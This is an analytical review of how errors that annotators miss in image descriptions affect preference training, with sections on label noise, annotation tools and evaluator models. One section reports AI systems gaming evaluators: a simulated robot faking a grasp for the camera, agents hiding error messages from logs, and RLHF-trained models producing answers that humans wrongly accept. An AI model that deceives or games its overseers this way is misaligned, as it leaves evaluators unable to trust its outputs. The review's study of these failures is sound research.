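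Models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) therefore describes DPO as giving each token a reward and adding up the rewards. This makes it possible to trace one overlooked error through training, where its effect depends on how the developer collected the data.

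In segment-level correction, an annotator might change "green" to "blue" in the kitchen description but miss the calendar, so that both responses mention it. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *TAB-PO*, a paper about extracting structured data from text, that the training effects of tokens shared by two responses cancel exactly until the responses first differ, because the preceding text is identical. Shared tokens after that point follow different text, so their effects need not cancel.

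The description mentions the calendar after the apron, so the calendar belongs to the second group. Training makes "calendar" more likely after a passage about a blue apron and less likely after a passage about a green one. An apron's colour has little to do with calendars, so the two effects should nearly cancel. The model will probably keep inventing calendars about as often as before.

Fodeh and colleagues point out that the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses. It can fall even if the corrected word, "blue", becomes less likely, as long as the rest of the comparison improves by more.

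Yu and colleagues changed the loss so that corrected segments count for more. In place of the ordinary log probability of a response, they use

log π(y | x) = (1/N) [ Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ Σ log p(corrected tokens) ]

Here, x includes the image, and each p depends on x and the text so far. N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, which prevents longer responses from scoring higher. They set γ to 5. If an annotator misses an error, its tokens count as unchanged, so each has a fifth of the weight of a corrected token.

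If N differs between the two responses, the shared tokens no longer cancel exactly. Suppose the annotator changes "green" to "blue", deletes the eleven-word clause about the calendar, and misses the wrong number of lemons. If each word is one token, N is 108 for the original and 97 for the corrected version. The word "four" then has a weight of 1/97 in the preferred response and 1/108 in the rejected one, so training pushes the model slightly towards "four", about a tenth as strongly as towards "blue". If the corrections made the response longer, training would push the model slightly away from "four".

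Ranking carries a bigger risk, because an annotator who misses an invented calendar may prefer the response that mentions it. If so, the rejected response doesn't contain the same error to cancel its effect, and training makes the model more likely to mention the calendar, along with everything else in the preferred response.

Unlike correction, ranking can also reduce errors that nobody noticed. Over many pairs, training discourages an overlooked kind of error if it is more common in rejected responses, which can happen because careless descriptions contain errors of every kind.

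Because unmarked claims count as accurate in M-HalDetect, a reward model trained on it will learn to give high scores to errors like those annotators overlooked.

A developer could also train the model to imitate the corrected text. The loss in this supervised training is the negative sum of the log probabilities of all the tokens in the text, so the missed error "calendar" counts as much as the correction "blue". The model wrote "calendar" itself, so it presumably gave the word a fair probability already, and imitation raises it further. If the annotator misses errors, the corrected text is therefore riskier to imitate than to use as one half of a preference pair.

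In all these formats, the model may learn about words instead of images. *DA-DPO* (2026) mentions a method designed to stop multimodal preference training from giving too much weight to language. If annotators often flag invented cats but rarely flag invented calendars, a model could reduce its loss by mentioning fewer cats, whether or not the photograph shows one.

### Random swaps and patterned mistakes

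Researchers who study wrong labels usually assume the errors are random. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which means a 5% chance of a wrong answer even when one clip is obviously better. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tests its method by swapping the labels of up to 30% of pairs, chosen at random.

Wu measured how many randomly swapped labels a reward model can tolerate, using about 160,000 pairs of text responses from the public dataset HH-RLHF. Wu trained two models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average difference in score between the preferred and rejected responses for DeBERTa, and swapping 32.6% halved it for Gemma.

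Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranks in the same order as the labels, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who monitored only accuracy would probably not notice that one label in ten was wrong.

If people prefer one response over another 80% of the time, a reward model should learn a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If the developer swaps 20% of the labels at random, that response wins only 68% of the time and the difference falls to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. The difference has nearly halved, but this doesn't by itself lead to worse choices, because the model still ranks the same response first.

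More worryingly, the model changed its preference on 11% of the test pairs when 10% of labels were swapped. Accuracy hardly fell because most of the changes for the worse were offset by changes for the better. The models also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Longer image descriptions tend to contain more hallucinations, so rewarding length there would tend to reward hallucination.

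Wu then had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with a model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the smaller the gain from choosing. With 50% swapped there was no gain, although the reward model trained on those labels gave its choices higher scores as it had more responses to choose from. Researchers and annotators had agreed on just 63% of the original labels, which already contained mistakes, so these tests show only the effect of adding more.

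It also mattered which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the signal nearly disappeared in both models, and DeBERTa changed its preference on 40% of the test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the largest differences changed its preference on 23%, close to the 20% for random swaps. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs.

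Missed errors also affect close pairs most. An annotator who notices 70% of errors mislabels 22% of pairs in which one item has one error and the other has two, but about 1% of pairs in which the counts are one and five. Wu's close pairs were close in score, though, which can happen because people's tastes differ, even when no error is hard to see.

If mistakes are random and their rate is known, developers can correct for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a method called Robust DPO:

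L_robust = [(1 − ε) L(y⁺, y⁻) − ε L(y⁻, y⁺)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the share of labels that are wrong, and L(y⁻, y⁺) is the loss with the label reversed. Subtracting this reversed loss removes, on average, the effect of the wrong labels. When ε is 0.5, the labels are pure noise and the formula divides by zero. According to the guide, most real annotation has an error rate of 5% to 20%.

The correction can backfire if the mistakes have a pattern. Suppose 90% of a dataset's pairs resemble the first case, with 22% of labels wrong, and 10% resemble the second, with 81% wrong. The overall rate is 28%. At the start of training, a correction based on that rate multiplies the effect of every pair by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. Most pairs of the second kind push the model towards inconspicuous errors, and the correction more than doubles their effect.

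*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes the more realistic assumption that the chance of a wrong label depends on the content of the pair. It tested text-only models with simulated flips, and deliberately limited the flipping model to length-based features to imitate the mismatch between the estimated and real causes of flips. For image descriptions, a useful estimate would have to depend on how hard each error is to see, which length can't reveal.

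### When evaluators see only part of the evidence

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research as Christiano and colleagues' paper, describes an early example of this problem. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked to the judges as if it was grasping the object. More judges wouldn't have helped, because they would all have watched from the same angle. OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

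*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses such cases mathematically. In the paper's model, evaluators see only part of what happened, form beliefs about the rest, and prefer whatever they believe went better. Given unlimited comparisons of this kind, training maximises how good the results look to the evaluators, which may differ from how good the results are.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour that looks best to evaluators is not truly the best, it must have at least one of two faults, which the paper calls deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, evaluators overestimate the behaviour more than they would overestimate the best one. In overjustification, the behaviour sacrifices real quality to stop evaluators from underestimating it. Neither requires any intention to deceive. In the paper's examples, an AI agent installs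 software and evaluators read only a log. The agent learns to hide error messages or to fill the log with unwanted detail, depending on what evaluators assume when the log doesn't show what happened. The same analysis applies to DPO.

In image descriptions, deceptive inflation would mean producing descriptions whose errors annotators tend to miss. Overjustification might mean describing at length where each object is, so that annotators can confirm it, although users don't need to know. The match is loose because the proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, whereas an annotator might notice an object one day and miss it the next. Annotators can also see the whole photograph, so they are limited by attention and time, which a developer can do something about.

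Lang and colleagues also found that developers could in principle correct for what evaluators don't see, if they knew enough about the evaluators. For example, if they knew that annotators notice 90% of conspicuous errors and 30% of inconspicuous ones, they could divide the number of flags of each kind by those rates. On average, this would give the true counts of two and three errors in the second case. But if annotators never notice some kind of error, they make the same choices whether or not it is there, so no amount of feedback will show how much it matters. In four small simulated tests, accounting for the evaluator's limited view led to the best behaviour three times, while the ordinary method never did.

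Later evidence from real people is disputed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted more of their mistakes. They accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%, and in one version of the story task they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The trained models' programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for, which is close to the predicted shift from visible errors to hidden ones.

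In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the original study's code. During training, the program cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model didn't see the stories at all. When the researchers supplied the full stories in one version of the task and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, but they didn't retrain the programming models or repeat the tests with people.

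The story results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. They are better evidence about training where neither the model nor its judge can check the facts, because such training can reward almost nothing but persuasion. Reward models for image descriptions usually receive the image as input, so they are closer to the repaired experiment, but their labels still come from annotators who may have overlooked part of the image.

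### What has been tested on image descriptions

The experiments on swapped labels and persuasive answers used text or code, and Lang and colleagues used simulated software tasks. For images, *DA-DPO* trains on 180,000 pairs in which the worse response came from a weakened image or from a language model told to insert errors. Researchers could measure the effect of the errors annotators miss by having them rank some pairs like these, training one copy of a model on the annotators' labels and another on the known answers, and comparing which errors remain.

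The closest evidence is indirect and comes from the test in which people found fewer invented objects after Yu and colleagues trained their model on corrections. The table shows the percentage of each version's 146 responses that got positions or numbers wrong.

| Version | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Trained only on VQAv2 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| With corrections, ordinary DPO | 11.6 | 11.6 |
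| With corrections, weighted DPO | 7.5 | 14.4 |

Wrong positions and numbers became less common as invented objects became rarer, although most of the fall in number errors came from VQAv2. If training had replaced visible errors with less visible ones, wrong positions and numbers might have become more common. The two kinds of DPO differ by only six responses for positions and four for numbers, which could easily be chance. However, people graded these responses, so any error they overlooked is missing from every row.

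Another of Yu and colleagues' tests avoids this weakness by using a program to compare the objects in a description with labels that people had already given the image. They used it to check whether models invent objects that suit the scene, which annotators are most likely to believe. Across living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets, their trained model's hallucination rate for common objects was on average 1.7 percentage points higher in the matching scene than overall. The difference was 5.0 points for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA 1.5. They don't give the figure for their own model before training, so the corrections may not be the reason for its smaller difference. The test also covers only the 80 kinds of object labelled in MS-COCO, which don't include calendars.

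## Trials of methods that direct annotators' attention

Developers who want annotators to miss fewer errors can change the checking task. To know whether a change works, they need to count the errors annotators miss in descriptions whose errors are already known. Few trials with people have done this. Most measure how long the work takes or how good the finished text seems, and a method can improve both while annotators miss as many errors as before.

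### Asking smaller questions

The number of judgements an annotator makes about a description depends on the form she fills in. For the kitchen description, an overall rating is one judgement, while checking by sentence takes five, by claim twenty and by word sixty. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) used four forms for a related task, checking whether a generated image matched its prompt. Annotators rated the match on a five-point scale, judged each word of the prompt, answered questions about it, or chose between two images.

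Smaller questions make it harder for annotators to stop at the first error. An annotator who is asked whether a calendar hangs on the wall at least has to think about the wall. But questions that are too small can miss errors in how details are combined. In van Miltenburg and Elliott's example of a woman in a black shirt and a red skirt, "red" and "shirt" each match something in the photograph, but "red shirt" is wrong. A question about the calendar also repeats the description's mention of it, which may suggest to annotators that it is there. In Loftus's experiment, even neutral questions about absent things made people somewhat more likely to report them a week later.

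Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2025), in *Unblocking Fine-Grained Evaluation of Detailed Captions*, had people check 1,400 descriptions of 100 photographs, each described by fourteen models. Five annotators judged each of the 10,216 sentences in the context of its paragraph, and the majority decided. Anyone who rejected a sentence had to explain why. For example, annotators responded to a sentence about the number 16 on the side of a racing car in a mural by writing that the number was on the front.

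This takes about 51,000 judgements, but the written reasons make them more useful to a developer. Suppose each annotator has a 32% chance of catching the invented calendar, as in the earlier example, and that their misses are independent. A majority of five would flag it 19% of the time, but at least one of them would flag it 85% of the time. One annotator's note that the wall is bare gives someone a reason to check the image again. Sentences that everyone accepts have no such note, because annotators don't have to explain why they accept a sentence.

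A checklist is based on the image instead of the description. In *PerceptionRubrics*, each of 1,038 images has a list of about ten facts. Some are essential, and a description that gets any of these wrong scores zero. The rest are details that models had got wrong. A list for the kitchen might include the child and the number of lemons. Such a list directs annotators to facts the description leaves out, which a sentence-by-sentence check can't do.

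The checklists come from long descriptions that three models write, criticise and rewrite together. The researchers discard an image if the models can't agree on one best description, so people verify only descriptions on which the models agree. This saves work, but errors should be rare in those descriptions, and all three models have already missed any that remain. The descriptions average 770 words, which would mean more than 250 claims if they were as dense as the kitchen description. People are unlikely to check that many claims carefully in what the paper calls a "lightweight verification". A language model then compares new descriptions with the checklist, so the published scores don't show whether checklists help people find errors.

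### Ranking, rewriting and correcting one word at a time

In *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of producing training data from image descriptions. Annotators ranked four responses, rewrote one response by hand, or used a new tool for token-level correction. With the tool, the annotator reads to the first wrong word, then picks a replacement from the model's 20 most likely alternatives or types her own. The tool deletes everything after that word, and the model continues from the corrected text. For example, if she changes "green" to "blue", the model writes a new sentence about the lemons, which may repeat the wrong number.

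Three annotators each worked on 21 prompts, seven with each method, and no one saw the same prompt twice.

| | Ranking | Rewriting | Token-level correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 336 s | 681 s | 330 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 684 s | 711 s | 516 s |
| Prompts that yielded an acceptable response | 11 | 21 | 21 |
| Annotators' workload rating (0–10) | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Comparisons won, judged by GPT-5.5 | 28.6% | 54.8% | 66.7% |

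Token-level correction takes half as long as rewriting by the median, and 27% less time by the mean, which determines what a developer pays. Some of the saving comes from recurring errors. If a description gets an apron's colour wrong three times, a person rewriting it has to find all three errors, but after one early correction the model usually gets the later mentions right. One annotator complained that ranking meant keeping a very long context in mind. People compare poorly from memory, so this is a reason to expect annotators to miss more errors when ranking.

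The trial didn't count the errors annotators missed, though. The annotators decided for themselves when a response was acceptable, so 21 out of 21 means only that they had stopped finding faults. When people compared the two kinds of edited response, they preferred token-level correction in 54.8% of pairs. With so few prompts, that could easily be chance.

The tool also colours each word by the probability the model assigned it. One annotator found it faster to check the improbable words first. This works when the model gives its mistakes low probabilities. But a model that invents a calendar because kitchens often have one may give "calendar" a high probability. The colours would then draw the annotator's attention away from a claim she is already inclined to believe.

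### Looking before reading

If a description influences what annotators see, they might do better to inspect the image before reading the description. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this approach in CHAI, a method for describing short videos. Experts first label each video using a list of about 200 features, including some that people often forget to mention, such as camera shake, shifts of focus and on-screen text. A model drafts a caption from the labels. An expert compares the draft with the video and writes a critique that explains what is wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model revises the caption, and the expert keeps improving the critique until the caption seems right. A reviewer then checks the critique and the caption.

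In one video, four men play with water balloons. The draft caption gave one man a blue balloon he wasn't holding, put another on the wrong side of him, and added a light blue stripe to shorts that had only a logo. The expert listed these mistakes and several others in plain sentences, and the model rewrote the caption. She didn't have to worry about style, so she could spend more time on the video.

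Labelling first seems to improve the drafts. Each video gets five captions, covering its subject, scene, motion, spatial layout and camera work. The drafts scored 4.4 out of 5 for camera work, which models without such labels describe poorly, and between 3.3 and 3.8 for the rest. It's less clear that labelling makes people better at checking. About 50 people label features and only about 20 of them write critiques, so the person checking a caption may not have labelled that video.

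Cen and colleagues say that a user study found their method more accurate and efficient than editing captions by hand. The supporting data are quality ratings, not results from a controlled trial. The project's best annotators rated more than 20 captions from each of several datasets on a scale where 5 means nothing needs changing.

| Captions | Average length | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, with minimal instructions | 110 words | 3.2 |
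| CHAI drafts before human critique | 395 words | 3.9 |
| PerceptionLM, drafted by a model and edited by people | 50 words | 4.0 |
| TUNA-Bench, written by trained annotators | 200 words | 4.1 |
| CHAI after critique and review | 405 words | 5.0 |

Cen and colleagues warn that scores for different datasets aren't directly comparable, because the videos and the level of detail differ. The gap between PerceptionLM and CHAI therefore can't be used to measure the advantage over hand editing. The CHAI drafts and final captions describe the same videos, so the rise from 3.9 to 5.0 is better evidence that the critiques fixed visible problems. But the raters worked on the project that produced the final captions and would probably overlook many of the same errors. Even if the raters missed nothing, finding no faults in 20 captions would be compatible with faults in up to 14% of the dataset.

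The five captions for a video took 15 minutes in total, about as long as crowdworkers took to write captions a quarter of the length. Experts label the features on a separate platform, so the full time per video is presumably longer. Training takes the most time, because a new annotator needs one and a half to three months of paid practice. Of more than 600 applicants, only about 20 went on to write critiques and about 8 became reviewers.

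Cen and colleagues also tested how faulty critiques affect training. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to damage the experts' critiques in different ways and trained a model on each version. The table shows how often each model scored the revised caption above the draft (guessing would give 50%) and how closely its own captions matched the experts' wording.

| Critiques used in training | Preferred the revised caption | Match with experts' wording (BLEU-4) |
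|---|---|---|
| A false correction introduced | 47.1% | 12.1 |
| A necessary correction removed | 56.6% | 12.5 |
| Errors named without saying how to fix them | 67.2% | 13.4 |
| Experts' critiques before review | 73.1% | 14.8 |
| Experts' critiques after review | 89.8% | 18.2 |

False corrections lower precision, the share of an expert's corrections that are right. Removing a correction lowers recall, the share of errors that the expert corrects, so it simulates an error the expert missed. With either kind of damage, the model performed close to chance. This is unusually direct evidence that incomplete checking can harm training, but the damage was extreme, because the researchers altered every critique that contained a correction. An expert who misses something in one caption out of five should do much less harm. The test also took its right answers from reviewed captions, so the model trained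 on reviewed critiques may have gained something just by learning the reviewers' habits.

### Bonuses and planted errors

CHAI's reviewers earn more when they find more mistakes. For a set of ten videos, a reviewer earns $15 if the annotator was at least 90% accurate, rising to $35 if accuracy was 30% or lower. The annotator earns $30 for the set, plus a $5 bonus for high accuracy on every task or minus up to $15 for low accuracy.

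Paying reviewers for corrections should make them more willing to flag doubtful claims, which would counteract the tendency to miss errors when they are rare. It also tempts them to flag correct work, so annotators can appeal and managers make random checks. Neither person is penalized for an error that both overlook, and the annotator may even get a bonus for it. Training on reviewed critiques gave much better results than training on unreviewed ones, but nobody has separated the effect of the bonus from the effect of having a second person check the work.

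A developer who plants errors in a description can reward annotators for finding them, because the developer already knows what they are. Airport security systems similarly insert a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tell the screener whether they caught it. A developer could change true claims in a description into false ones, give annotators feedback on these, and restore the original claims afterwards.

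The annotator in the earlier example checks 1,000 claims, of which only 20 are false. With her stricter criterion, she catches 10 of the false claims and wrongly flags 37 true ones. If the developer makes another 130 claims false, 15% of the claims she reads are wrong. If this returns her to her original criterion, at which she catches 70% of errors and flags 10% of true claims, she catches 14 of the 20 real errors but also flags 85 true claims. The developer therefore finds four more real errors but has 48 more false alarms, which somebody has to recheck.

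Planted errors also provide an estimate of an annotator's miss rate, which is hard to get any other way. If she catches 91 of 130 planted errors, her miss rate on errors like these is 30%, give or take 8 percentage points. The estimate is useful only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Changing "cat" to "bus" in a description would make her look more accurate than she is and teach her to expect obvious mistakes.

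Caruso and colleagues' results suggest that without the planted errors, feedback could backfire by reminding annotators how rare errors are. If 15% of claims are false, the same feedback should keep them alert.

Developers could also raise the prevalence of errors by mixing in descriptions from weaker models, whose mistakes are genuine. In Gordon and colleagues' dataset, about 3% of GPT-4o's sentences were wrong, compared with 54% of MiniGPT-4's and an average of 23.5% across all fourteen models. An annotator who reads the models' descriptions in random order has little reason to assume that the next sentence is right. But she might learn to recognise the stronger model's style and check its descriptions less carefully. The developer also has to pay for checking the weaker models' text, which may have no other use.

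### Letting a model point to likely errors

Some reward models score every token in a description and can highlight the ones that are probably wrong. In a small trial of these highlights, three annotators corrected captions from PixelProse, a large collection of machine-written captions. They took 33 seconds per caption with highlighted tokens and 111 seconds with only a verdict on the whole caption. The annotators timed themselves, and each worked on different captions in the two conditions. They checked one another's corrections, but the published comparison covers speed and not the number of errors left, so it doesn't show whether they saved time by checking only the highlighted words.

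Gordon and colleagues trained a caption critic, VNLI-Critique, that decides whether each sentence matches the image, given the preceding text, and can also describe what is wrong. Its training sentences had been judged by people in the same way as those in the test. The critic ranked the fourteen models by accuracy in almost the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.98 on one measure, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is limited evidence that it can flag individual errors, because a critic that missed half of every model's errors would produce the same ranking.

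A language model also rewrote the sentences that the critic had rejected. Factual accuracy among incorrect sentences improved by 46% on one dataset and 51% on another, and human evaluation confirmed the gains. So the critic's explanations are good enough for a model to act on, but this doesn't show whether an annotator who reads them will find more errors than one working alone.

Identifying the wrong words in a sentence is harder than rejecting the whole sentence. Wada and colleagues trained a detector that marks wrong words and suggests replacements. It scored 15.8 points higher than GPT-4o on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But it needs a human-written description of each image for comparison, because they consider the image alone insufficient for reliable detection. Someone therefore has to examine each image carefully first, and if their description omits an object,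 the detector may flag a true claim about it. The system in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* instead extracts the claims from a response and compares each one with the image. It provides feedback for training a model, but could presumably also flag errors for people.

A model can also be used to select which items people review. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labels the data and another estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. People review only the labels rated most likely to be wrong. This saved up to 90% of the human work, and on most datasets, models trained on the resulting labels came within two percentage points of models trained entirely on human labels. The tasks were classifying images and text and answering closed questions about medical images, all simpler than checking a paragraph. Lin and colleagues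 treat human labels as correct, so their results can't reveal errors that people miss.

Sorting the items also helps by raising the prevalence of errors among those the annotator checks. Suppose a model picks the 100 most suspicious of 1,000 claims, and these include 16 of the 20 false ones. If the annotator catches 70% of the errors in this group and flags 10% of the true claims, she finds about 11 errors and raises about 8 false alarms. She found 10 errors when she checked all 1,000 claims, so she does slightly better while reading a tenth as many. However, no one checks the four false claims the model left out. Her false-alarm rate might also rise, because the true claims she sees are ones the model rated as suspicious.

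In *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026), people first correct a model's draft annotations, and a verifier model then sends the ones it is least certain about back for another look. Every item therefore gets at least one human check. But the developers retrain the verifier on the corrected data after each round, so if annotators repeatedly accept a certain kind of error, the verifier may learn to accept it too.

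Disagreement between models can signal possible errors without a trained critic. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, generated nine descriptions of each image, three from each of three models, and pointed out where they differed. Fifteen blind and low-vision people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with this help as with a single description. They judged which claims to distrust without being able to check the images. They also rated the descriptions as less reliable overall, so some of the improvement may come from greater suspicion of all claims.

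A sighted annotator could settle such disagreements by looking at the image. But she would not be alerted to an error that all the descriptions share, as is also the case with M-HalDetect's sets of four descriptions.

### What evaluator models overlook

Flags can only be as good as the model that produces them. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four models as judges of answers about images. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote good answers, then made copies with errors such as a labrador in place of a dalmatian or a statue that wasn't in the park. People reviewed the altered answers and removed those with overly obvious errors. The table shows the percentage of the remaining errors that did not affect a model's verdict.

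| How the model judged | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, overall score | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| One answer, scored on separate aspects | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| One answer, with the good answer for reference | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |
| Both answers side by side | 13.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Both answers, compared on separate aspects | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |

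Judging each aspect separately helped most when the model had only one answer to judge, much as smaller questions might help a person. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and it generally made models' judgments worse when they compared two answers using detailed rules. Some models also mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score, so a developer who used only the scores would miss some of the errors the models had noted.

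The low miss rates for side-by-side comparison overstate how well the models detect errors. Khan and colleagues also included altered answers that people considered just as good as the originals. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared such pairs without separate aspects, it rated the two answers as equally good only about 15% of the time, so it preferred one answer almost as often when nothing was wrong as when there was a real error. Single scores have a similar problem: GPT-5.4 changed its overall score for 56% of the real errors, but also for 52% of the harmless changes. Some of those harmless changes may have made an answer slightly worse, since they came from attempts to insert errors. Even so, the percentages in the table reflect how often models react to a change more than how well they recognise mistakes.

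Gemini may also have had an advantage, because it wrote both versions of every answer. Newer models probably do better, and the test left out the easiest errors, so these rates shouldn't be used to predict how many flags an annotator would be missing today. The study is valuable for its design, which compared several forms of the same task using errors the researchers already knew about. Repeating the comparison with human annotators would answer most of the questions about which form to give them.

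### When flags do more good than harm

Hospitals have long used software that marks suspicious places on scans. The marks can help a radiologist find something she would have missed, but they can also make her search the rest of the image less carefully and miss more unmarked targets. Automation bias can also lead a radiologist to accept a wrong suggestion from software that assesses mammograms. Penquitt and colleagues found that suggested labels also influence people who annotate photographs.

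Highlighting some claims in a description makes them look wrong and implies that the others are right. An annotator may reject a true claim about a half-visible kettle because "kettle" was highlighted by mistake. She may also pass over "calendar" faster than she would have without the tool because it wasn't highlighted.

Suppose an annotator checks 1,000 claims, of which 150 are false, and catches 105 of the errors (70%) without help. A model then flags 120 of the errors, and she confirms them all. She checks the unflagged claims less carefully and catches only 35% of the other 30 errors. Her total rises from 105 to about 131, so the flags are clearly worth having. But she now misses about 20 of the 30 errors that the model missed, compared with 9 if she had worked without flags.

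The benefit depends on which errors the model flags. Suppose 100 of the 150 errors are conspicuous and the annotator catches 90% of them unaided, while the other 50 are inconspicuous and she catches 30%, which again makes 105. The table shows how many she catches if the flags cover 80% or 50% of the errors. In the "from the start" columns, she sees the flags while she reads and catches unflagged errors at half her unaided rate. In the "afterwards" columns, she checks the whole description before she sees the flags.

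| Errors the model flags first | 80%, from the start | 80%, afterwards | 50%, from the start | 50%, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous ones | 125 | 129 | 94 | 113 |
| Both kinds equally | 131 | 141 | 101 | 128 |
| Inconspicuous ones | 134 | 147 | 109 | 143 |

Good flags help in every row of the table. Weaker flags do harm when they mostly mark errors the annotator would have noticed anyway, because she then misses more unflagged errors than the flags help her catch. With flags on 75 conspicuous errors, she catches 94 errors instead of 105, and her chance of catching an inconspicuous one falls from 30% to 15%. Even these flags help a little if she checks the description before looking at them, but then she no longer saves time by skipping the unflagged claims. The 70% cut in correction time in the trial of highlights could therefore be real, but a careful developer would have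 to give it up to avoid missing unflagged errors.

These figures assume that she accepts every correct flag and rejects every false one. If the model also flagged 85 true claims and she accepted half of those flags, she would mark about 42 correct claims as errors. Asking her to point to the evidence in the image before she accepts a flag might reduce these mistakes, and a short written reason would let a reviewer check her decision.

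Some evidence suggests that models and people miss different things. For example, GPT-4o's disagreements with ImageNet's re-annotators exposed some of the annotators' mistakes. But Ehsan and colleagues' results suggest that some errors are hard for both to detect.

A critic's training data probably affects how often it misses the same errors as annotators. VNLI-Critique was trained on majority judgements, so when most annotators overlooked an invented object, the sentence was labelled correct. The reward model that highlighted tokens was trained on captions into which a language model had inserted errors, so its labels didn't depend on anyone noticing them. A critic trained this way is more likely to flag errors that annotators miss, provided that the inserted errors resemble those that models actually make.
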